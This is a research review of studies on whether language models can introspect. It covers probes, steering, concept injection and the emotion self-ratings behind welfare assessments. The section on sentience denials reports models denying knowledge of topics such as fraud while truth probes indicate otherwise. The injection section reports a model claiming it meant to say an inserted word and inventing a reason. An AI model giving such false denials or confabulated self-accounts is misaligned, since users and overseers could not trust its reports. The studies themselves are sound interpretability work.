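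For each sentence, they averaged the model's activations at one layer over all the tokens and computed a score along a chosen direction. They labeled sentences above the median 1 and the rest 0. The prompt listed sentences with their labels, followed by a new sentence for the model to label. It described the labels only as a score for "the activation of your brain".

One of the directions, the moral direction, came from a probe trained to tell acceptable behaviour from unacceptable. The others were principal components, ordered by how much the activations vary along them, from most to least. Llama 3.1 8B became more accurate as the number of examples grew. It did best on the moral direction, and better on early principal components than on late ones, but it fell well short of a linear classifier that read the activations directly. Li and colleagues concluded that models can monitor a small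 part of their own activations.

The labels came from activations, but a model might get them right from the sentences alone. If it learns from the examples that one label goes with wrongdoing, it can label "I told my baby I hated her when she cried" correctly without monitoring its internal state. Li and colleagues say they don't claim to have found abilities beyond ordinary in-context learning, which is learning a task from examples in the prompt.

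Singh and colleagues removed this shortcut by shuffling the moral labels among the sentences before training the probe. Every sentence still has a score along the probe's direction, but the direction no longer matches anything a reader would notice. The model's accuracy fell almost to what it would get by always giving the more common label. A 70-billion-parameter Llama and a small Qwen model gave similar results.

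For the principal components, they trained a linear probe on the average of each sentence's token embeddings. A token has the same embedding in every sentence, and averaging discards word order, so the probe's input shows which words a sentence contains but not how the model processed them. With the same number of examples, the probe predicted the labels from the first principal component at least as well as the model did, and results for other components were similar. The component may only reflect a property of the sentences themselves, perhaps one as superficial as their length.

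The embedding result shows that a model could reach the original accuracy without access to its later activations. The shuffled-label result is harder to interpret, because a model might have access to its main states but fail to report an arbitrary direction, just as a person can tell whether they are hungry but can't report the activity of a random set of neurons. A direction fitted to random labels probably captures little of the variation in the activations, and Li and colleagues had already found that such directions are hard to report. They also note that neurofeedback in the brain is easier to learn when the signal follows the brain's usual patterns of activity. They do not appear to have published a reply to Singh and colleagues, who acknowledge that a better version of the experiment might still demonstrate privileged access.

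*In-Context Neurofeedback* held the text constant. Four models had to repeat one sentence for 50 turns. After each turn they received a score from 0 to 100, computed from a probe for sentiment, morality or truth, and they had to raise it without knowing what it measured. Someone reading the transcript couldn't tell what it measured either. The feedback had a significant effect in the expected direction in 45 of 120 settings, and the effects were small. The experiment mainly tested whether models can control a state, so a model that failed might still be able to report it.

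### Competing answers

*Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models* (Steinmetz Yalon, Goldstein and colleagues, 2026) examines a state that is harder to guess from the text. The researchers gave a model a false claim, such as "the capital of France is New York," and then asked it for the capital. Some prompts credited the claim to Encyclopedia Britannica and others to an anonymous Reddit post. The model reasoned in writing before it answered.

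To measure how strongly the model represented "Paris" during this reasoning, they copied its activations, one at a time, into a separate run of the same model. Each copied activation replaced the one for "x" in the sentence "Sure, I'll tell you about x", which the model then continued. An activation scored 1 if the continuation mentioned Paris and 0 otherwise. They call the average score over layers and tokens the belief dominance of "Paris". "Belief" here means a representation that can guide the answer, whether or not the model treats it as true.

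They then sorted the scores into low, middle and high, showed the model 30 labelled prompts without explaining what the labels meant, and had it label others. Llama 3.3 70B and Gemma 3 27B were right 42% to 54% of the time, compared with 33% for random guessing.

Singh and colleagues tried to predict the same labels from the embeddings of just two names. One probe received the subject of the question and the false answer ("France" and "New York"), and another received the true and false answers ("Paris" and "New York"). The inputs left out the rest of the prompt, so they didn't indicate that the prompt contained a false claim. The table gives the share of labels each predictor got right.

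| Predictor | Llama, true answer | Llama, false answer | Gemma, true answer | Gemma, false answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model itself | 0.46 | 0.54 | 0.48 | 0.42 |
| Probe on subject and false answer | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.50 |
| Probe on true and false answers | 0.49 | 0.57 | 0.55 | 0.48 |

The probes did at least as well as the models in every column. Singh and colleagues suspect that the labels partly reflect how common the names are, because models recall facts about common names more reliably.

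However, the comparison favours the probes, which were trained on 450 prompts, while the models were given 30. The 900 prompts also appear to be 300 questions in three versions each, and Singh and colleagues say they split the prompts at random. Unless they kept the versions of a question together, about three quarters of the test prompts had the same two names as a prompt in the training data. Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues used different names in the examples and the test. The table is therefore good evidence that the names carry much of the information, but weaker evidence that the models relied on them.

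Random guessing is also too low a standard for the models, because the three labels are not equally common in the test data. The published figures imply that always giving the most common label would be right more than half the time for at least one of the four sets of labels. On macro-F1, a measure that gives the three labels equal weight, the models scored 0.40 to 0.46, compared with 0.17 to 0.24 for always giving the most common label.

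Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues do not cite the critique, but their paper includes three tests that bear on it. In one, the labelled examples used different kinds of prompt from those in the test. Accuracy barely changed (45%, compared with 47%), so the models weren't just responding to phrases such as "Encyclopedia Britannica", though they could still have been responding to the names.

Another test had each model predict both its own labels and the other's, using 356 of 1,000 cases where the two models' scores disagreed. Each model predicted its own labels better. This is the best evidence in the paper against a purely text-based explanation, since both models read the same text. But a model could predict its own labels better by using its familiarity with each name, which is an internal state but not the one the labels measure. Also, in all 356 cases, Gemma's scores were extreme and Llama's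 were closer to zero. If Gemma's labels are generally more extreme than Llama's, that difference alone could help each model predict its own labels.

The last test changed the activations but not the text. When Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues added an activation that encoded the false answer, Gemma labelled that answer "high" in 47% of cases, up from 17%. Across both models, the labels moved an average of 0.52 steps in the expected direction, compared with 0.09 when the added activation encoded an unrelated name. Singh and colleagues reply that altering a model's representation of a name would also change its label if the model worked out the label from the names. Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues accept that ordinary processing of the altered content could explain the shift. They also point out that they used the same measure to define the labels and to choose the activation they added.

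### How much computing can the observer use?

Whether a report shows privileged access depends on what information the observer can use. An observer with only a linear probe on word embeddings has very little, while one with a copy of the model can recompute every activation, even its score along a direction fitted to shuffled labels.

This is why Song and colleagues compare introspection only with what a third party with no special knowledge of the case could find out using no more computation. Slower hardware doesn't count as more computation. Introspection can make mistakes, as long as the third party would make more. They would consider excluding very low-level states, because a shortcut to the value of a single neuron doesn't seem like introspection.

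By this definition, Llama's labels for principal components are clearly not introspection. The embedding probe is just as accurate and takes far less computation. Once trained, it only averages a sentence's embeddings and takes a weighted sum of 4,096 numbers, while running an 8-billion-parameter model takes roughly 16 billion arithmetic operations per token. A report about a state that first appears in layer 20 is more likely to qualify, because the model has already computed that layer and an outsider might have to run most of a similar network to match it.

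A copy of the model would give the same report using the same amount of computation, so the definition works only if the third party has no copy, which the condition about special knowledge presumably ensures. But developers have copies and can attach probes to them. A self-report would be useful to them mainly when it takes less work than building a probe, or when nobody knows what to probe for.

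Song and colleagues applied their definition to reports of sampling temperature. Four GPT and Gemini models wrote sentences about elephants, unicorns or murlocs (creatures from a video game) at temperatures from 0 to 2. Regardless of the actual temperature, the models nearly always called it high when asked for a "crazy" sentence and low when asked for a factual one. They judged their own temperature no more accurately than other models did when given the same prompt and sentence, and none did better than guessing.

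Temperature is an unusual internal state, however, because the program applies it after the model has computed its probabilities. It can affect the model's activations only through the words already sampled, so a model's failure to report it is weak evidence about whether the model can report states that are present in its activations.

Some researchers don't think introspection requires privileged access. Comșa and Shanahan deliberately leave it out of their definition, and note that some philosophers and psychologists play down its role in people too. Lindsey finds Song's definition, which requires it, more compelling. A happiness rating can track a state without privileged access, but it then gives researchers no information they couldn't get from reading the conversation.

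### Predicting one's own behaviour

In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) trained a model to predict its own behaviour in hypothetical situations, and trained a second model on records of that behaviour. One could, for example, ask both models for the second letter of the first model's reply to a given prompt. According to the overview *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), the first model was more accurate, which suggests that it used information the records did not contain. Song and colleagues cite the result as evidence of privileged access.

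Binder and colleagues acknowledge that the original model could have succeeded by simulating itself, working out the reply internally and then reading off the second letter. Singh and colleagues accept that this would be privileged access, because an observer can't get the reply from the prompt alone. But they argue that it requires no metarepresentation, since the model extracts the letter from the reply without representing anything about its own states. The other model is also not the strongest possible rival, because anyone who can use the original model could send it the prompt and look at the reply, probably with about the same amount of computation. On a strict reading of Song's definition, the result might therefore not count.

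Happiness ratings could work the same way. A model might compute how cheerfully it would continue the conversation and base its rating on that. The rating would then track whatever activations make its replies cheerful, even if the model never monitored those activations.

Models don't show this advantage on every task. *Agentic Large Language Models* also describes a study in which models judged whether sentences were grammatical. A model's judgements matched its own probabilities for those sentences no better than they matched other models' probabilities. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026) notes that some of the models in that study were fairly small. Binder's models had also been trained for the task, so their success doesn't necessarily show what models can do without that training.

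### Preferences that no text reveals

Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, gave models preferences that nobody could guess from a prompt. They invented 100 tasks, such as choosing a condo for Macbeth or a refrigerator for Thor, and gave each task five attributes with random weights between −100 and 100. The character always preferred the option with the higher weighted sum.

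Suppose Macbeth weighs only two attributes, with weights of 80 for ceiling height and −30 for floor area. A condo with values of 1 and 0 on those attributes scores 80. One with values of 0.5 and 1 scores 40 − 30 = 10, so Macbeth chooses the first condo, which has the higher ceiling and smaller floor area. The researchers trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini on 50 choices for each character and never showed the models the weights.

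The researchers used 50 new choices per character to estimate the weights each model had learned, and asked the model in separate conversations to state those weights. They also asked the untrained versions of the models the same questions, to check whether common sense was enough to answer them correctly.

| Correlation between | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Random weights and learned weights | 0.84 | 0.87 |
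| Learned weights and the trained model's statements | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| Learned weights and the untrained model's statements | 0.10 | −0.01 |

Common sense was little help in guessing the weights, and the models couldn't infer them from their own choices because they had made those choices in other conversations. The statements were only moderately accurate, since a correlation of 0.54 accounts for 29% of the variance. After further training on correct statements for half of the characters, the correlations for the other half rose to 0.74 and 0.75. The highest correlation researchers have found for people's reports of the weights behind their own choices is about 0.80.

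That extra training also improved the models' reports of preferences they already had. For new characters, the correlations rose from 0.46 to 0.71 for GPT-4o and from 0.40 to 0.70 for GPT-4o-mini. This is weaker evidence of privileged access, because an observer could guess many of these preferences from common sense.

Singh and colleagues call this "the most carefully controlled positive result in this literature", but doubt that it shows a model monitoring its own decisions. As Plunkett and colleagues acknowledge, training a model to make the choices may also have taught it to state the weights without looking inward. The model could have learned that Macbeth likes high ceilings the same way it learns any other fact about him. Extra training on correct statements made the models more accurate, so learning to choose had not taught them to state the weights as well as they could, but this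 doesn't show where the statements come from.

The preferences are also hidden only from some observers. Singh and colleagues point out that anyone who sees enough of a model's choices can estimate the weights, as the researchers did using 50 choices per character. But the models' statements came from ten requests per character. Ten choices between two options provide at most ten bits of information about five weights, so an observer limited to ten choices would get much rougher estimates. The statements might therefore still count as privileged by Song's definition.

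This design works because training puts the preferences in the model's weights, where someone reading a conversation can't see them. It doesn't extend easily to a passing state such as happiness, which normally arises from the conversation. Researchers can instead change the activations without changing the text, as in concept injection. Singh and colleagues agree that this satisfies privileged access by design, but they suspect that models that detect an injection may be responding to anything unusual.

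## Do models' ratings of themselves match probes of the same states?

Models' ratings of themselves matched probes of the same states only weakly in the study that comes closest to the paired test. Martorell and Bianchi tested eight models with 1 to 27 billion parameters (three Llama, four Gemma and one Qwen). Each model had 100 ten-turn conversations with Gemini 2.5 Flash, which played the user. After every reply, the researchers asked the model how happy, interested, focused or impulsive it was. They asked each question in a separate copy of the conversation, which they then discarded. This gave them 1,000 ratings for each of the 32 combinations of model and state.

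### Before and after the question

The researchers compared each rating with the matching probe score at several positions. One score covered the whole reply before the question. Another came from the token just before the model wrote its rating, where a probe may partly pick up the answer itself. A third came from the start of the model's next reply in the original conversation, which contained no rating question.

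The table shows how much the rating rose, in standard deviations, when the score rose by one standard deviation. The figures are averages over the eight models, adjusted for differences between conversations and for trends over the ten turns.

| State | Reply before the question | After the question | Start of the next reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Happiness | 0.11 | 0.33 | 0.04 |
| Interest | 0.02 | 0.27 | −0.02 |
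| Focus | 0.03 | 0.09 | 0.03 |
| Impulsivity | 0.03 | 0.09 | 0.01 |

Before the question, the association between the score and the ratings was positive and significant in 13 of the 32 combinations, and the score explained an average of 2.0% of the variance in the ratings in those 13. After the question, the association was positive and significant in 19 combinations, and the score explained an average of 13.6% of the variance in those 19. Across all 32 combinations, the average was 1.0% before the question and 8.4% after it.

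A researcher's conclusion about a model can depend on where the score is measured. In the Llama model with 8 billion parameters, interest ratings rose by 0.88 standard deviations for each standard deviation increase in the interest score measured after the question, but by only 0.11 for the score measured before it.

Noise in the probes could hide part of the earlier relationship, but the noise would have to be severe. Explaining 2.0% of the variance corresponds to a correlation of about 0.14. If the true correlation were 0.5, the product of the reliabilities of the rating and the probe score would have to be about 0.08, which would happen if the reliabilities were, for example, 0.4 and 0.2.

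Average ratings of happiness, interest and focus rose by 0.70, 0.86 and 0.46 points between the first turn and the tenth, while the probe scores for all three fell. When the researchers left these trends in the analysis, 11 of the 32 associations were significantly negative and only 7 were significantly positive.

### How asking changes the score

Asking the model about one of the four states shifted that state's probe score by a median of 3.1 standard deviations from its value at the start of an ordinary reply. On average, the scores moved towards sad, bored, distracted and impulsive. But asking the model how long its last response was had almost the same effect. It lowered the interest score by 5.2 standard deviations, compared with 5.3 for the question about interest. So the shift doesn't come from asking about feelings in particular.

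The scores may move towards boredom and impulsivity partly because the model is about to give a very short answer, whatever its mood. To produce bored responses for the interest probe, the researchers told the models to keep responses minimal and avoid details. To produce impulsive ones, they told them to favour quick action. Every rating question ends with an instruction to give a single number with no explanation.

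The question also changes how the conversations rank by score. The correlation between scores at the start of two successive replies was 0.41 to 0.58, depending on the state, but the correlation between scores after a question and scores at the start of the next reply was at most 0.17. A conversation with an unusually high happiness score therefore often no longer scores unusually high compared with the others once someone asks about happiness.

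A model's rating is associated mainly with its state after the question that asks for that rating. Happiness ratings had an association of 0.33 with the happiness score after the happiness question, but only 0.07 with the same score after the length question. A model asked how happy it is "right now" could therefore be reporting, somewhat accurately, a state that the question helped to create. To test this, Martorell and Bianchi asked models how they had felt while writing their last response. The new wording raised the association with the earlier score by at most 0.05, and the association never exceeded 0.11.

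Kassam and Mendes (2013) found that in people, too, being asked to report an emotion can alter the physiological response to it. Lieberman and colleagues (2007) found in a brain-imaging study that choosing a word for the emotion on a photographed face reduced activity in the amygdala, a region involved in emotional responses, more than other tasks with the same faces did. The parallel with models is loose, because the effect Lieberman and colleagues found depended on naming an emotion, and a question about length would presumably not have produced it.

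Other self-reports may depend less on the question. Kumaran and colleagues traced Gemma's stated confidence to information the model stored right after its answer, before anyone asked for a rating. Reports of confidence and mood may work differently, so a result for one may not hold for the other.

### One rating and four states

A rating that tracks happiness in particular should predict the happiness score better than it predicts the scores for interest, focus and impulsivity. Psychologists call this discriminant validity, and the standard check is a multitrait-multimethod matrix, a table of correlations between several traits, each measured by several methods. Martorell and Bianchi made a similar comparison, using all four scores read after the same question. The matching score had the strongest association with the rating in 9 of the 32 combinations, compared with 8 expected by chance.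 In the 3-billion-parameter Llama model, the focus ratings had an association of 0.67 with the happiness score and 0.03 with the focus score.

The ratings also resemble one another more than the probe scores do. Ratings of happiness and focus correlated at 0.42, but the corresponding probe scores from before the question correlated at −0.05. A model would produce this pattern if it based several ratings on a general impression of how well the conversation was going.

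Some of that impression may come from the user. The researchers asked each model to rate how happy, interested, focused or impulsive the user seemed, and then to rate "the assistant" on the same traits. The model's self-ratings had associations of 0.27 to 0.38 with its ratings of the user, and 0.31 to 0.44 with its ratings of the assistant. For focus, the self-ratings were more strongly associated with the ratings of the user than with those of the assistant.

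### Are the probes good enough?

Poor probes could have produced most of these results, so it matters that the researchers also checked the probes in two ways that didn't use ratings. When they steered pairs of responses in opposite directions, another model picked the intended one in 63% to 97% of pairs, with a median of 82%. When they instructed models to respond happily or sadly within the same conversations, the probes' happiness scores differed by a median of 3.1 standard deviations. For the other states, the medians ranged from 2.0 for impulsivity to 6.7 for focus. The probes can therefore detect large, deliberate differences, but they may still be bad at measuring the smaller ones that arise without instructions.

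Martorell and Bianchi also steered each model along its own probe direction throughout the conversation, the question and the answer. The ratings moved in the expected direction in 25 of the 32 combinations and in the opposite direction in two. On average, steering one way rather than the other changed the ratings by 2.1 points for happiness and about one point for each of the other states.

This suggests that the ratings meet the grounding criterion, but it doesn't show when the state matters. To find out, the researchers steered only some parts of the run in the 3-billion-parameter Llama model. The table gives the change in the rating, in points.

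| State | Steering throughout | Only before the question | Only from the question on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Happiness | 0.46 | −0.01 | 0.47 |
| Interest | 0.65 | 0.02 | 0.64 |
| Focus | 2.75 | 0.81 | 1.86 |
| Impulsivity | 1.54 | 0.04 | 1.36 |

Steering before the question moved the probe scores for the preceding reply by 9 to 16 times their usual standard deviation, but barely affected any rating except focus. When only the last reply was steered, even the focus rating changed by just 0.05 points. This is stronger evidence of a mismatch than the weak correlations, because the conversation's text stayed the same and the change was far larger than any that arises naturally, but it comes from only one model.

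Some of the steering effect may also not be specific to the probe direction. The researchers repeated the test with 20 random directions of the same length in the two smallest Llama models. The probe direction moved the rating more than every random direction did in four of the eight combinations, but at least one random direction moved it more in the other four.

The study is also limited because the researchers rounded the models' weights to 4 bits, which saves memory but may alter the activations. The probes could pick up the user's mood as well as the mood that a response expresses, because Sofroniew and colleagues found that emotion probes follow the emotions of any character in the text. A model with 27 billion parameters is also small compared with the best current models. Within the range tested, though, larger models were not consistently better at reporting the state before the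 question. Size made a significant difference in three of eight tests, and in those three, doubling it changed the association by at most 0.04.

### A more favourable first version

The first version of the paper, titled *Quantitative Introspection in Language Models*, concluded that small models can track their own emotional states. Its main results came from the same 3-billion-parameter Llama model, and it also compared the model's ratings with probe scores from before the question. The correlations ranged from 0.40 for focus to 0.76 for interest. In the revised paper, the corresponding associations for that model range from 0.01 to 0.06.

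Several things changed between the versions:

- The number of conversations rose from 40 to 100, and the new set includes the 40 topics meant to widen the range of states.
- The researchers now divide each entry of a probe direction by its variance, so that a few highly variable entries don't dominate.
- The first version's main correlations pooled all turns and conversations. The revised analysis allows for differences between conversations and for trends over the turns.
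- The revised paper adds readings after the question, neutral questions such as the one about length, and steering of separate parts of the run.

Martorell and Bianchi don't say which change caused the difference. Pooling can't fully explain it, because the first version also found correlations of 0.26 to 0.65 at the first turn alone, where no trend over time could have produced them. In the revised paper, the first-turn correlation averaged over all models and states is 0.13.

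The choice of probes or conversations must also have affected the results. In the paper's first version, the Llama model's interest score rose during the conversations, along with its ratings. In the revised version, that score fell while the ratings still rose. If such choices can reverse a trend, then whether a rating agrees with a single probe is weak evidence of whether the rating is accurate.

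The first version also treated steering as confirmation that ratings depend on the measured state. That conclusion still partly holds, but the later experiments suggest that ratings depend mostly on the model's state while it reads and answers the question.

### Do models believe their denials?

A probe can also test whether a model represents its own answer as true. In *No Reliable Evidence of Self-Reported Sentience in Large Language Models*, Kaiser and Enderby (2026) used such probes to test models' denials of sentience. They asked Qwen, Llama and GPT-OSS models with 0.6 to 120 billion parameters yes-or-no questions such as "Is it true that you have subjective experiences?" They also asked the same questions about humans and about language models in general, and added negated versions.

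The researchers trained the truth probes on questions with known answers, such as whether humans can get bruises. On ordinary questions like these, a probe could succeed just by predicting whether the model was about to write "yes". To separate the answer from the belief, they also gave each model the questions with instructions to always answer "yes", and again with instructions to always answer "no". They also included questions about whether the model knew about subjects such as making weapons, which models often deny knowing about.

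Over 51 general questions, Qwen3 32B gave "yes" an average probability of 0.97 for humans and 0.12 for itself. The best truth probe, a logistic regression, gave 0.98 for humans and 0.07 for the model. The other model families gave similar results. Among the Qwen models, the average probability of claiming sentience fell from about 0.59 in the smallest to 0.05 in the largest, and the probe's output also fell.

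When the researchers forced Qwen3 32B to answer "yes" to questions about the model's own sentience, the logistic regression still indicated "no". A probe based on the difference between average activations did much worse, with its output rising from about 0.15 to 0.79. Such a difference may include the influence of the forced answer, which a regression can subtract. Martorell and Bianchi's probes also start from a difference between averages.

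Kaiser and Enderby also checked whether the probe could detect false denials. The model denied knowing about subjects such as fraud and cybersecurity, while the probe indicated that it did. These subjects were not in the probe's training data, but the questions had the same form as the training questions about weapons and drugs, which the researchers had labeled "yes". The probe may therefore have partly learned how to respond to questions of that form.

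When Qwen3 32B was told to focus on its own processing before it was asked the questions, its average probability of claiming sentience rose to 0.31, but the truth probe's output stayed low, at 0.05. Much of the rise came from a few questions, such as whether the model could attend to its own mental states.

The probes reflect the model's interpretation of a question, even if that interpretation is wrong. When asked about senses such as hearing and smell, which the models lack, Llama 3.1 70B gave "yes" an average probability of 0.58, and the truth probe gave a similar value, 0.54. Some models write out their reasoning, which suggests that they often took "you" to mean the user.

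Kaiser and Enderby conclude there is no clear evidence that the denials are lies. But an honest denial can still be mistaken, and their probe measures what the model represents as the right answer, not whether the model is sentient. They also read the activations at the end of the question, and by then the model could have formed this belief only because it was asked, or repeated one it learned in training, without drawing on any other state.

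### Ratings in Anthropic's welfare assessments

Anthropic can make similar comparisons in much larger models. It publishes the results of its welfare assessments in system cards, the reports that accompany its models. According to Martorell and Bianchi, Anthropic's 2026 card for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 reports at most moderate correlations between the models' sentiment ratings and emotion probes.

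Anthropic's card for an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, also covers both self-reports and emotion probes. *Model Welfare*, a summary of that assessment, reports that the model's expressed preferences correlated with the probe readings, and gives this as one of several reasons for slightly more confidence in the model's reports. The correlation is encouraging, but it could arise because the subject of a question affects both measurements.

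The way an interview begins can also change the probe readings. *Fable and Mythos Model Welfare*, a commentary on the later card, reports that when questions to Mythos 5 opened by announcing an interview with Anthropic's welfare team, its probe readings for joy and tranquillity rose and those for sadness and fear fell. Ratings and probes could therefore agree during a welfare interview but give a misleading picture of the model in ordinary use. A better comparison would include readings from conversations in which nobody had mentioned welfare.

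Models also comment on the reliability of their reports. In *Claude Opus 5*, a discussion of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for that model, thezvi notes that the model called its own reports unreliable 97% of the time. It also said 74% of the time that it might be answering positively only because of its training. These warnings are also self-reports, so training could have produced them too.

Anthropic's card for the more recent Claude Mythos 5.1 describes the model's view of its circumstances as mildly positive, with sentiment ratings in line with those of other recent models. The ratings could be similar because the models have similar internal states or because they had similar training, and the ratings alone aren't enough to tell which.

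### When models choose their own words

In *When Models Examine Themselves*, Dadfar (2026) let models describe their processing in their own words. Dadfar prompted the model to write 1,000 numbered observations, called "pulls", of what happens when it processes the question "what are you?", and invited it to invent vocabulary. Llama 3.1 70B often used words such as "loop", "recursive" and "circular".

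For each of 50 runs, Dadfar counted the loop words and computed the lag-1 autocorrelation of activation size, which is the correlation between the size at one token and the size at the next. Runs with more loop words tended to have higher autocorrelation (r = 0.44). Dadfar interprets this as a sign that the vocabulary tracks the model's computation.

The word matches the statistic only loosely, because high autocorrelation means that neighbouring sizes are similar, whether or not they loop. The sizes 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 have a lag-1 autocorrelation of 1 although nothing repeats, and the sizes 1, 5, 1, 5, 1 have one of −1 although they alternate perfectly.

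The model's words could also produce the statistic. Each word it writes becomes part of the input for the next, and Dadfar measured activations at layer 5 of 80, where they probably still depend heavily on the current token. If a model writes "recursive loop" in line after line, the repetition could raise both the word count and the autocorrelation, even if the model isn't monitoring anything.

Dadfar's main control was to have the model write about roller coasters, knitting and other subjects that involve loops. These 25 texts contained about nine times as many loop words, but the correlation almost disappeared (r = 0.05), so the words alone are not enough to produce it. A similar control failed for "surge" and related words. Their correlation with the largest activation size was 0.44 during self-examination and 0.60 in descriptions of things like ocean waves. Dadfar accepts that the correlation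 for "surge" words isn't specific to introspection.

The difference between 0.44 and 0.05 is also less certain than it looks. With 50 runs in one group and 25 in the other, the standard test for comparing two correlations gives z = 1.63 and p ≈ 0.10. Although only one of the correlations is significant, the difference between them is not significant at the 5% level.

The control texts also differ in form from the lists of numbered observations, so they don't rule out an effect of repetitive formatting. The word "pull", which is part of the task's format, correlated with autocorrelation at 0.40, almost as strongly as the loop words. Dadfar didn't adjust the word counts for text length, arguing that deeper self-examination produces longer text. He points out that the control texts were longer than the lists and showed no correlation, but length could affect the correlation in a repetitive list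 and not in an essay. A closer control would use the same numbered format to describe an outside subject. Dadfar did this with a forest at dawn, but only in the behavioural part of the study, on closed models whose activations he couldn't record.

The results for Qwen 2.5 32B are harder to dismiss as chance. Uses of "mirror" and related words correlated at 0.62 with slow variation in activation size, and at −0.09 in the control texts. The difference is significant (p ≈ 0.002), and the correlation barely changed after Dadfar adjusted the activation measure for length. But different words and statistics matched in Qwen than in Llama, and Dadfar had not registered the pairings in advance. The controls also had the same difference in format.

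Researchers could test whether the text alone explains the correlation between a model's self-ratings and the probe readings by giving a finished transcript back to the model as someone else's writing and recording its activations again. If the correlation remained, the text would be enough to produce it. If it disappeared, the activations would depend on whether the model was describing itself, though its words might still not be reports of those activations.

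## Does changing an internal state change what the model reports?

Steering can show whether a state affects a report, because it changes the activations while the conversation stays the same. The evidence is clearest for the first word of the answer, because later words also depend on what the model has already written.

Martorell and Bianchi tested this with numeric ratings, which changed mainly when they steered the model during the question and answer. Most other researchers have used concept injection and asked for a simpler report of whether the model notices anything.

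### Injecting a concept

Lindsey developed this test on Anthropic's Claude models. To get a vector for "bread", he recorded the activation just before the model's reply to "Tell me about bread" and subtracted the average activation for the same request about other words. He made vectors this way for 50 randomly chosen words. He then told the model that a researcher could inject "thoughts" into its activations, and asked whether it detected one and what it was about. He added a word's vector to the model's activations from just before the question until the end of the answer.

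A trial counted as a success only if the model claimed to detect a thought before mentioning the word, and then named the right word. Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 succeeded in about 20% of trials with the best injection strength and the best layer, which was about two thirds of the way through the model. Without an injection, the released Claude models made no false claims in 100 trials. Choosing the best layer and strength after seeing the results probably makes the 20% slightly too high, but it can't explain the difference between 20% and zero. If the true rate of false claims were above 3%, 100 trials would very probably have included at least one.

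Lindsey also tested whether an injection makes the model say "yes" to any question. He injected the same vectors while asking unrelated questions whose answer was "no", and found no increase in "yes" answers. The vector might instead make the model more likely to talk about bread, and the model might claim to detect a thought because that lets it bring bread up. In another version, he therefore invited the model to talk about any concept if it detected nothing. Opus 4.1 still detected the injection in 18% of 50 trials. Random vectors were detected less often, in 9 of 100 trials, even at a much higher strength.

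The model's reports depend heavily on the explanation in the prompt. When Lindsey left it out and asked only "Are you experiencing anything unusual?", injections raised the share of "yes" answers from 20% to 42%, but only 2 of the 50 responses suggested that the model had recognised the injected concept.

Lindsey also tested reports about a more natural state, the model's intention to say a word. He asked the model to read a sentence and say the first word that came to mind, but filled in an unrelated word, such as "bread", as its answer. When he asked whether it had meant to say that, the model usually called it an accident. If he injected the vector for "bread" into the activations before the answer, the model more often claimed that it had meant to say the word, and made up a reason. Injecting the vector during the follow-up question did not have a similar effect. The model's claim that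 it meant to say the word is false, because Lindsey chose the word, but the claim depends on what the model was representing before the word appeared.

### Noticing a change without knowing what changed

A steered model tends to talk about the injected concept, so it could name the concept correctly without recognising it. Lederman and Mahowald examined this in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* with 821 concepts and two large open models. Both models detected injections much more often than they named the right concept, and neither falsely reported an injection in the control trials (30 for Qwen and 50 for Llama).

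| Model | Detection at its best layer | Correct naming at its best layer |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 235B | 53.9% | 13.9% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 31.7% | 12.9% |

"Apple" made up 74.8% of Qwen's 4,733 wrong guesses and 21.3% of Llama's, more than any other word. Qwen also gives "apple" a probability of 97% when it is just asked to name a word. If the models could partly read the injected concept, their wrong guesses should have been related to it, such as "cake" for "bread". Instead, they were mostly common, concrete and pleasant words.

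Lederman and Mahowald then stopped steering at the end of the question. Qwen still detected injections about as often as before, but it mentioned the right concept much less often when the injection was at a later layer. Wrong guesses appeared about 12 words into the response, whereas correct ones appeared about 43 words in when the injection was at layer 35. These results are consistent with the model detecting an anomaly, guessing "apple", and producing the right word only if continued steering pushes it towards that word.

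Some of the detections may not be real either. At many layers, Qwen was just as likely to say "yes" when asked whether a different model had received an injection. Even at one of the better settings, it claimed in 29% of coherent answers to feel that it had hands, and it agreed in 16.3% that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. At the same setting, it said "yes" more often when asked about an injection into itself, so Lederman and Mahowald still conclude that the models can detect injections. But the "yes" rate alone overstates how well they do so.

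### Less sure of "no"

Sridharan argues in the blog post *Introspection or entropy?* that injections raise entropy, meaning they make models less certain of any answer. Lindsey's control questions could have missed this effect because he counted answers rather than measuring their probabilities. Suppose the log odds of "yes" are −10 for "Is the Earth flat?" and −2 for the question about an injected thought, and that an injection adds 4 to both. The probability of "yes" then rises from 0.005% to 0.25% for the first question and from 12% to 88% for the second. The most likely answer changes only for the second question, so a count of answers would probably miss the effect on the first.

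Sridharan therefore measured log odds in 14 open models, using 50 concepts, seven layers and five injection strengths. On average, injections raised the log odds of "yes" on the detection question by only 0.01 more than on factual questions (95% interval −0.14 to 0.16). But the models varied widely, with a difference of 4.14 in one small Qwen model and −2.83 in a larger one. The interval is too narrow to reflect this variation. An interval that treats the 14 models as a sample would extend at least 1 in each direction.

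Answers that started as the firmest "no" moved the most towards "yes". When Sridharan used questions with obvious "yes" answers, such as "Is the Earth round?", several models moved towards "no". Both results fit the idea that injections shrink the log odds towards zero. Shrinking could produce some "yes" answers when the program draws tokens at random, but it stops at even odds, so it can't by itself explain cases where "yes" replaces "no" as the more likely answer.

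In another test, the researcher asked whether the model detected a thought about a particular concept, such as oceans, after injecting either the vector for that concept or one for a different concept, such as masquerades. The matching vector did not produce a significantly larger shift towards "yes" in any of the 14 models. This is evidence against models reading the content of their internal states, but it fits Lederman and Mahowald's view that models detect a change without identifying it.

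Sridharan notes that the post does not test the Claude models and that its results don't rule out other forms of introspection. Averaging over many layers could also hide an ability that appears at only one or two of them, like the one Lindsey reported.

### Detection that does not reach the answer

In a comment on Sridharan's post, a member of another research team objected that the vector was still active while the models answered. This adds noise and makes a model more likely to name the concept whether or not it has detected anything. In its own study, *Latent Introspection* (Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues, 2026), that team switches the vector off before asking the model.

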